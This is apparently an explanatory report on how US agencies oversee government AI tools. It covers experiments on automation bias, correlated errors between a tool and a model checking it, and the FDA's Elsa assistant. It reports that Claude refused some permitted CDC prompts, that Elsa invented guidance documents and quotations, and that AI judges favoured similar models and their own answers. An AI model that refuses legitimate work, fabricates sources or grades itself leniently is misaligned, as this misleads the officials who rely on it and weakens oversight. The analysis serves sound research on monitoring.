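The inspected hospital provides another check, because it reads a draft of the report and replies before publication. Its managers have good reason to object to a false accusation, but little reason to volunteer a problem that the inspectors missed. Like the team's own comparison with the sources, this check guards mainly against invented claims. The office could measure omissions with fairly little work by having someone who has not seen the summaries read thirty transcripts in full, list the important points, and then count how many the summaries left out.

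### AI at the tax service

In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reported a problem similar to the one at VA. VA had assessed one note-writing tool but allowed two others to be used without the same safeguards. The IRS was using AI for hundreds of purposes and in some cases had not yet assessed the risks (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

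Earlier counts were lower. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 126 active uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were research projects exempt from publication. The remaining 61 match the number FedScoop found for the IRS in the Treasury's public inventory. A taxpayer checking whether AI had played a part in a decision could therefore have looked up fewer than half of the agency's uses. FedScoop also found that the Treasury had classed only one of at least 16 IT-related uses at the IRS as high-impact. IT tools seldom decide anybody's case, so that ratio isn't alarming in itself, but a classification is hard to trust if nobody has assessed the risk.

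The Treasury watchdog had come closer to examining output in an earlier report, on the chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions. Wrong answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns, as Cohn (2026) noted in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*. But the IRS's data on how the chatbots perform were unreliable, so the agency itself could not properly tell whether they worked, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

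The watchdogs at both agencies had too little evidence about what the AI had produced, and switching to a different AI model would not have given them more. An auditor can collect its own evidence, for example by asking the chatbot a few hundred tax questions with known answers and marking the replies. The Dutch audit office came closer to this when it tested government algorithms one by one.

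## Experiments on catching an AI's errors

The VA inspectors published no figure for how many of Copilot Chat's errors their checks catch. Experiments can produce such a figure because the researchers know beforehand which of the AI's answers are wrong. Most experiments use people as checkers, but some use a second AI model, which an understaffed overseer is likely to try.

### People as checkers

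In experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm's prediction no more often than the expert's, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to machines in particular. A second study gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

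This is only partly reassuring, because a claimant who loses her benefit over a wrong suggestion is no better off if the officer would have believed a colleague just as readily. Other experiments measure how much worse people do when the advice is wrong than when it is right or absent, and the drop can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

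The experiment closest to the warehouse worker's case is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits, including food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

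Caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly on their own, 76% with the best chatbots (which were right at least 96% of the time), and 57% with the worst (right 53% to 73% of the time). On 35 of the questions, some participants saw a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers got 38% of these right without a suggestion, and a wrong one cut that by 18 percentage points, to about one in five. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which caseworkers got right at least 75% of the time without a suggestion. Accuracy on those fell by about two-thirds.

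Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, whatever the quality, and spent 37 seconds on a typical question, compared with 38 seconds in the control group. They also rejected good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%. Telling staff to be more sceptical would therefore make them reject more correct suggestions as well.

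These caseworkers don't decide claims, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. An officer with the file and the rulebook should do better if he consults them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which doctors in Pakistan could consult ordinary reference material. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. These averages cover all six cases, and both groups had unaltered advice on three of them, so the loss on the other three was probably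 nearer 28 points.

The order of work may matter. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times. Those 38 errors are about 7% of all assessments, but this rate can't be compared directly with the caseworkers' figure because the 560 include assessments where the AI's advice was sound. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

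Some of the older evidence probably exaggerates automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working faster, to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four without such evidence all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Training or selection may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task less often than members of the public did.

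The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. The benefits officer can accept the summary without any work, but would have to read to page 96 to find the surgeon's letter.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many policies respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to review the output. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this can make matters worse. If people are bad at catching an algorithm's errors, the requirement gives little protection but still looks like a safeguard, which reduces scrutiny of the tool and lets agencies adopt algorithms that should have worried them. When someone is harmed, the agency can point to the reviewer. VA leaders said something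 close to this about the chat tools.

Some evidence supports the part about appearances. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, had 7,651 people rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, and having a human review the algorithm's recommendation removed at least some of the difference. A reviewer who approves every recommendation might raise the fairness ratings just as much.

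Green allowed that human oversight could be a reasonable compromise if it worked, so a reply has to show that it can work, not just that people disagree with the machine. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges often override algorithmic recommendations, and in one experiment they followed a risk score 70% of the time. Whether this helps depends on which recommendations they reject. The review describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

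A much larger experiment had encouraging results but measured errors only indirectly. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. In districts where a typical share of judges had both the assistant and training in its use, courts resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Fewer appeals could mean fewer mistakes, but people also fail to appeal because they lack money or cannot see what went wrong. One measure of the judges' writing came from a language model, although experts had validated it.

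*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing how AI advice is presented helps doctors avoid its errors. In the trial, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

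So human oversight can work better than Green feared if someone designs and measures it. Green's objection still seems right about a rule that requires only a reviewer and a signature. An agency could answer it by planting known errors in the work its reviewers check and reporting how many they catch, but few of the policies described so far require this.

The traffic light has a weakness, however. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When a model makes an error on its own, other models may make the same one.

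### Ten thousand files and two models

Suppose a tool decides 10,000 files and gets 5% of them wrong. A second model decides the same files and also gets 5% wrong. Staff review only the files on which the two disagree. If each file has a yes-or-no answer, two wrong answers always match, so nobody reviews a file that both models got wrong.

The number of such files depends on the correlation between the two sets of errors, usually written r. If r is 0, knowing that the tool has erred tells you nothing about whether the checker has. If r is 1, they err on exactly the same files. When each model errs on a share p of the files, both are wrong on a share

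p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the general version, which allows the error rates p₁ and p₂ to differ: p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)). The results for p = 5% are as follows.

| Correlation r | Tool's errors that escape | Tool's errors flagged | All files flagged |
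|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| 0.3 | 168 | 332 | 665 |
| 0.6 | 310 | 190 | 380 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is about twice the one before it because the checker's mistakes also cause disagreements. At r = 0, for instance, the 950 flagged files are 475 the tool got wrong and 475 the checker got wrong.

A manager who sees only the flags would probably prefer the system with r = 0.6, because the two models agree on 96.2% of files rather than 90.5% and staff have fewer than half as many to review. But about twelve times as many errors go undetected. The manager can't tell this from the flags alone, because better models also produce fewer of them. Two models that each erred on about 1.9% of files, with no correlation, would also flag 380 files, but only about four errors would go undetected, rather than 310.

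The table also assumes that staff settle every flagged file correctly, which seems unlikely given the experiments on people. If they get one flagged file in five wrong, 215 wrong decisions remain in total at r = 0 and 386 at r = 0.6. In some of these cases, the tool will have been right and the reviewer will have wrongly sided with the checker.

### How often models err together

The overall rate of agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors because good models agree mostly by both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong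 options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of that overlap, because two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. But they are unlikely to explain all of it, as Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a task without a multiple-choice key.

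Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compares it with the share expected by chance, c_exp:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so only agreement above 82% counts. For yes-or-no files and equal error rates, k equals the r in the table. Goel and colleagues refined the measure for multiple-choice questions, so that it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and includes a model's confidence in each option.

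Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The markers were more generous to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. The markers still favored similar models after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy, and this preference extended beyond a marker's own family. The researchers also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

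Undetected errors can fall even as two models' errors become more correlated. Suppose a tool and the model checking it each improve from a 10% error rate to 3%, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Undetected errors fall from 370 to 184 in 10,000 files, so claimants are better off, but the share of the tool's errors that the checker catches drops from 63% to 39%. An overseer that relies on a second model should expect it to add less as tools improve.

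A checker that is weaker than the tool can also mark correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark all the others, with its own answers as the key. Each marker gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It scored more accurate models too low, because it rejected their right answers to questions it had got wrong. An audit office with an older or cheaper model than the agency's could therefore report its own model's errors as the agency's.

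Adding more models is an obvious remedy, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k voters are worth:

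k / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Nine models with an error correlation of r = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost no accuracy. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagree, and on those a model's "error" may just be an unusual reading. But official decisions often depend on such readings, and if all nine models share one, comparing their answers won't reveal the alternative.

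Choosing a checker from a different company helps a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 freely downloadable models on true and false claims. They looked at the models' answers and also at probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher.

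The formula shows why the gain was so small and why an agency might do better. When models err often, much of the overlap is due to chance, which lowering r doesn't reduce. At the 5% error rate in the table, nearly all of the overlap comes from the correlation, so the same drop in r from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the escaping errors from 196 to about 149. The benefit disappears if the unfamiliar model is less accurate. If it errs on 10% of files, about 220 errors escape even with r at 0.26, more than with a checker from the same family.

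Having a model judge its own work is probably the worst choice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. All eight ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. A grading rubric did not remove this preference. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced it slightly, by about 0.09 positions, so hiding the author's name does not solve the problem. An appeals office that asks a chatbot whether a refusal letter is well reasoned could get a biased answer if the same model drafted the letter.

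### From benchmarks to case files

Most of these results come from short questions with fixed answers, whereas a disability file is long and the decision has no fixed answer. This difference could make shared errors more or less common, but there are good reasons to expect more of them in real files.

The form of the answer affects how often models fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all of 67 models failed on the same question. On a set of hard science questions, this almost never happened in multiple-choice form, but it did happen when the models had to write their own answers. With four options and 67 models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by chance. The study also found that correlations between pairs of models understated how often the whole group failed by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. Free text also lowered accuracy in the food-stamp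 study, where Gosciak and colleagues tested a real chatbot on 89 questions. It answered 85% correctly with options and 76% without.

The checker may also repeat the first model's error because it sees only what that model produced. In the benchmark tests, both models normally see the same complete question. In an office, a checker that receives only the one-page summary of the warehouse worker's file can't find the surgeon's letter, however different its training, so buying it from another supplier wouldn't help. Giving the checker all 140 pages would remove this cause of shared errors at very little expense.

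An agency and its overseer will usually write different prompts, which might make their errors less alike. Kohli tried three versions of the prompt and found that the panel was still worth only about two votes, but these versions all reworded the same task. Asking a model to list every piece of evidence in the claimant's favour is a different task from asking for a summary, and might turn up different information.

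A hiring test is the closest this research comes to using case files. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with people's. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Part of this correlation must come from the human ratings, because an unusual human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

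They also simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, each using a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen by lottery, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the 20% isn't a count of mistakes. But it matters for appeals, because a claimant rated poorly by one model may get much the same rating from the next.

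The research suggests that r is well above zero, but it doesn't establish the value for any particular agency. Studies of different tasks have found values between 0.25 and 0.65, which would mean about 144 to 334 undetected errors in the example of the 10,000 files.

### Testing with known answers

An agency can measure r if it has files whose correct answers it knows. To get them, it draws a random sample of past files and has experienced staff decide them from scratch, without seeing what either model produced. It then runs the tool and the checker on the sample and counts the tool's errors, the checker's errors and the files that both got wrong. Some proposals would keep a share of live cases free of AI, which would supply correct answers continuously.

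Suppose that out of 1,000 files the tool gets 50 wrong, the checker gets 50 wrong, and 31 of these are the same files. The share that both got wrong is 0.031, the share expected if their errors were independent is 0.0025, and r is (0.031 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or 0.6. With only 31 shared errors the estimate is rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The agency can still rule out independence, under which it would have expected two or three shared errors. A sample of 100 files would be nearly useless, because it would contain only about three shared errors at r = 0.6.

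If the agency only wants to know how many errors get through, it can read a random sample of the files on which the models agreed, without estimating r. In the worked example, 400 such files would contain about 13 errors at r = 0.6 and one at r = 0. Few organisations will think to do this, because the agreed files are the ones the system marks as not needing review.

Getting trustworthy answers takes the most work. Gosciak and colleagues based their 770 questions partly on data about real mistakes in food-stamp cases and had two experts confirm each answer. They drafted the questions with GPT-4, which was fine for testing caseworkers but would be risky here, since a model may leave out the situations that models get wrong. Past appeals provide answers only for people who appealed. Past decisions are unsuitable if the officer had already seen the tool's suggestion. Planted errors are useful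 for testing human reviewers, but they don't help measure r because they aren't the errors that models make by themselves.

Where experts disagree on the right answer, the agency should record the disagreement and either leave those files out of the main count or report the results with and without them. It should also count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful awards, because two models might share few errors overall but still miss the same kind of medical evidence. Nearly all their shared errors would then be wrongful refusals of people with good claims.

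Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They give both models a statement and its opposite separately, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must have made an error, and if both models do this on the same pair, they share that error. The number of such pairs is therefore a minimum for the number of shared errors. In their tests on the models' text answers, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted.

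A consistency check would not have caught the missing letter. A model that has overlooked page 96 will answer no when asked whether the file contains a surgeon's statement that the claimant cannot stand for long, and yes when asked whether the file lacks one. Both answers are wrong but consistent with each other, and a second model that missed the page would give the same two. To catch errors of this kind, the agency still needs people who have read the file. It also needs to keep their answers, because it has to rerun the test whenever a supplier replaces either model.

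## Two US regulators working with commercial AI models

At VA, inspectors used the same chatbot as the staff they inspected. Some regulators use AI models made by companies they oversee. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and regulates medical devices, including those that run on AI. Its staff have had an AI assistant called Elsa since June 2025. In March 2026 the agency began replacing the model behind Elsa because of a dispute between the model's developer and the Pentagon over weapons and surveillance. The Department of Transportation has planned to use Google's Gemini to write most of the text of its new rules.

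### Elsa's first months

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, which it described as a tool for reading, writing and summarising. Reviewers, who handle drug applications that can run to tens of thousands of pages, could use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. The agency was also using it to pick out priority targets for inspection. Commissioner Marty Makary called the pilot "very successful", but the announcement gave no results from it. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, FDA sources had told STAT News that the launch was "rushed" and that the agency was exaggerating what the tool could do.

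*Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026) describes Elsa as a retrieval system that the consultancy Deloitte built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When a reviewer asks a question, such a system searches a store of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model, along with the question and some standing instructions. The model then writes the answer. It cannot use a page that the search did not find, so errors can come from the search as well as from the model.

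At first Elsa had little to search. The FDA had said at the launch that staff could use it to access internal documents, but a reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* said in July 2025 that Elsa had no access to agency files. Patient privacy was one concern, and the agency did not want Anthropic's engineers to see the files. The engineers also lacked the security clearances to work inside the FDA.

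Staff soon reported that Elsa made things up. CNN found that it cited studies that did not exist. The reviewer who spoke to NOTUS had stopped using it to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents and appeared to quote from them. The quotations were believable enough that colleagues searched the agency's network for the documents. Another employee asked Elsa for a link to a passage of law and got a broken one.

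The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, replied that anyone who knows language models knows "that they inherently hallucinate", and said the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training. The reply is accurate but incomplete. Invented guidance is among the easier errors to catch because a reader can search for the document, as a company's lawyers would have done if such a letter had reached it. Disclaimers are less effective against omissions, such as two cases of liver failure left out of a summary of side effects.

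### The order to drop Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

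On Monday HHS emailed staff that they could no longer log in to Claude through the department's system, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available. Elsa kept Claude for the time being, but a banner on an internal FDA website announced that Gemini, already in Elsa, "will become the primary model going forward".

One FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful of the available tools, with "no substitute" for study reviews, regulatory writing and statistical code. The employee also said Gemini was good for flirting but less so for study reports. These are one anonymous person's opinions, not test results. Reviewers had spent a year learning to write prompts for Claude, and the employee thought the decision would wipe out 18 months of work. The concern about prompts is better founded, because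 wording that works well with one model can work worse with another. The FDA's staff would have had to test their prompts again even if Gemini was the better model.

Elsa 4.0 followed in May. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a law firm's account of the announcement, lists new features including document generation, data analysis, web search and custom agents that can carry out a series of steps. The agency had also merged more than 40 data sources into a platform called HALO. Officials said reviewers used to bring data to the AI, but now "Elsa sits on top of our data". Elsa had become one of the ways staff find things in agency files, which a reviewer had said ten months earlier it could not see.

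The law firm does not name the model behind Elsa 4.0 in its account. The March banner is still the clearest evidence, and it suggests Gemini. The litigation over the order provides weaker evidence. According to court papers, one of Anthropic's partners had replaced Claude with a competitor's model to service an FDA contract, but the papers don't identify the partner or the contract.

### The litigation

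Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin of the federal court in northern California blocked the order and restored the situation as it stood on 27 February (Lin, 2026). The injunction left agencies free to do anything they could lawfully have done before that date, so it did not oblige the FDA to keep Claude in Elsa.

The judge gave her final ruling on 27 August, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. It justified the label in a four-page memorandum written after the President's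 order. The government had argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation, but backed away from this argument once the evidence showed that the company could not access a model after delivering it. Two days after the date on the memorandum, the official who wrote it emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

HHS lost on both constitutional claims. It won on a narrower claim, under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority, because the record did not show that its steps against Claude were final. Eight other civilian agencies, including the Treasury, lost on that claim as well as the constitutional ones. These rulings do not require the FDA to go back to Claude. An agency may still change suppliers for its own reasons, and after several months with Gemini the FDA might well prefer not to switch again.

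A second court reached the opposite conclusion about the Pentagon. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in a parallel case that the Secretary of Defense had acted reasonably in treating Claude as a supply chain risk and had not violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Wilczynski and Farrell (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The panel was split, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government had also appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. That appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and the case was still open in October.

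The D.C. decision concerns the Pentagon's purchasing, so it does not by itself stop the FDA from using Claude. It may still affect what suppliers are willing to tell their government customers. Anthropic had refused one of the two uses partly because it thought Claude could not yet do the job reliably. A developer often knows more than its customers about where a model fails, but it has a reason to keep quiet if it expects to lose contracts for saying so in public. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increases uncertainty for contractors.

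Suppliers can disrupt an agency's work as well. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also part of HHS, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. For a while, the model refused some of the agency's prompts because of a setting Anthropic had chosen for the general public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court's record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

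### Reviews that started with one model and finished with another

The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about a year after submission. A company that applied in October 2025 would have expected an answer around October 2026, and the agency's reviewers might have used Claude for the first five months and Gemini for the rest.

Suppose a reviewer asks Elsa in January for all the cases of liver injury in a trial and gets a list of twelve. In June a colleague asks again, and the new model lists nine. Chew and Yang warn that such a file could contain conflicting AI-generated analysis, which a company might use to challenge the decision in court as arbitrary. That challenge seems unlikely to succeed on its own, because human reviewers also disagree and courts examine whether the agency's final reasoning is coherent. The conflict might even help by leading someone to count the cases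 in the trial data. A file with only one AI answer is more worrying, because no conflict would give anyone a reason to check it.

For a time in March, both models were available in Elsa. This was an easy opportunity to run them on the same applications, see where they disagreed and have experienced reviewers settle the differences. Chew and Yang, writing that month, found little public information about the timetable for the switch, the testing plans or the standard the new system had to meet. The May announcement, as Hogan Lovells describes it, described new features and gave assurances but included no accuracy figures for either model.

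The Pentagon's procedure, as the California ruling describes it, shows that a government department can test a replacement model. To update a delivered Claude model, Anthropic trains a new one to replace it rather than patching it like ordinary software. Before using the new version, the cloud provider and the department run security tests and their own evaluations, giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. A drug regulator could follow the same steps with different prompts. It would need to do so even without a political dispute, because suppliers regularly retire their models.

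Companies under review can find out very little. FDA officials said at a conference in 2026 that the agency does not share Elsa's output, or the data in HALO, with outsiders unless a statute explicitly requires it. Chew and Yang, both lawyers, suggest that companies ask which model the FDA used on their submission, whether anyone validated it for that purpose, and how long the supplier keeps the prompts, but they point to no rule that obliges the FDA to answer. Companies can also request information under freedom-of-information law, and the FDA uses AI to process those requests too. One official said AI tools had made processing them about 85% more efficient.

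Going to court may not reveal much more, because the government could file an administrative record without any trace of the AI, as in the NEH case.

A drug company is still much better placed to contest a decision than the warehouse worker with the damaged spine. When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends a letter listing the deficiencies. The company knows its own trials better than the agency does, so it can spot a false statement about them. It can then ask for a meeting and appeal to more senior officials without knowing whether the mistake came from Claude, Gemini or a human reviewer.

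But companies only contest the mistakes that hurt them. If Elsa leaves out the liver injuries and the FDA approves the drug, the company has nothing to appeal, and the patients who might object have never seen the file. Makary also said AI was helping the agency identify low-risk facilities for a trial of one-day inspections. If the AI wrongly rates a factory as low-risk, its owner is unlikely to complain that the inspection was too short. Audits have to catch errors of this kind, since the people affected are unlikely to appeal them.

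### What the FDA asks of companies that use AI

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA set out seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug. In one example, a company is testing a drug with a life-threatening side effect. It wants to use an AI model to predict which trial participants are at low risk, so that they can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital.

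The company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much weight the model's output carries compared with other evidence and on how bad a wrong decision would be. Here both are high, because the model's output alone determines who goes home and a mistake could kill someone. The company then writes a plan for showing that the model is good enough for the role, covering the data, the training, and tests on cases left out of the training data. It carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough. Under the draft, companies should also keep checking a model while it is in use.

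Makers of AI medical devices face binding rules on changes. They can agree in advance with the FDA on a plan that describes their intended changes and how they will test each one. A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. A company that replaced the model in a diagnostic device because of a dispute between its supplier and a third party would still have to show that the device worked.

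It would be unfair to hold every use of Elsa to these standards, because the draft guidance exempts AI that only makes work more efficient, as long as it does not affect patients' safety or the reliability of a study. For example, a company may draft its application with a chatbot without sending the FDA any evidence about the chatbot. Using Elsa to summarise a meeting falls into the same category, and Makary told CNN in July 2025 that most staff were using it for tasks like this.

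Summarising side effects to support a safety assessment, one of the FDA's own examples at the launch, is harder to exempt because a wrong decision could injure patients. The decision relies more on the summary if the reviewer doesn't also read the reports behind it, but a reviewer who always read them would save little time.

According to Hogan Lovells, the FDA said in May that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This can't be literally true, because a reviewer can check what goes into a language model and what comes out but has no practical way to verify the process in between. The FDA probably means that a person looks at the output before using it. The experiments on caseworkers and doctors suggest that this catches some errors and misses many, and the FDA could measure how many its reviewers miss. A company that offered only this assurance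 for the model in the hospital example would not get past the fourth step.

The assurance may also have a legal use. If its experts verify everything, an agency can argue that its AI is never the principal basis for a decision and is therefore never high-impact.

The FDA could test Elsa properly because it has decades of finished reviews. It could have Elsa summarize old applications, then count how many of the safety problems that human reviewers found appear in the summaries. Unpublished files would be safer to use, because the agency publishes many of its reviews of approved drugs and a model may have learned the answers from them during training. The staff marking the results should also look for problems that the original reviewers missed. With such a test, the FDA could have compared Claude with Gemini in March and reported the result.

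The FDA could also have looked for errors that companies and reviewers share. Hogan Lovells expects companies to use AI to write and analyse material for the FDA and advises them to make their summaries easy for reviewers to verify. If a company writes a study summary with Gemini and the reviewer reads it with Gemini, both may miss the same weakness. Goel and colleagues found that models mark the answers of similar models too generously, and they could also overrate a persuasive summary of a weak study. Replacing Claude with Gemini may have reduced this overlap for some applications and increased it for others, depending on which model each company used. The FDA would have to ask companies which model they had used, and Chew and Yang want companies to ask the FDA the same question.

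Using Gemini also gives the FDA a supplier that it regulates. In 2025 the FDA cleared a feature of Google's Pixel Watch that detects when the wearer's pulse has stopped. Robert Califf, who led the FDA under two presidents and worked for Google's parent company in between, told NOTUS that partnerships with technology companies carry "kind of obvious" risks of conflicts of interest. He said the agency had not taken full advantage of AI under his leadership because of that concern, and he had come to think the new administration was emphasising the right things. But he said the work needed honest evaluation at every stage, with no favours for friends or political allies.

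### Too few reviewers

Staff losses give the FDA a practical reason to rely on Elsa. The agency went through layoffs and early retirements in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. A lawyer who works with FDA-regulated companies expected the shortage to last. Secretary of Health Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee in April that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. It would be hard to remove the tools now without making patients wait longer for new medicines.

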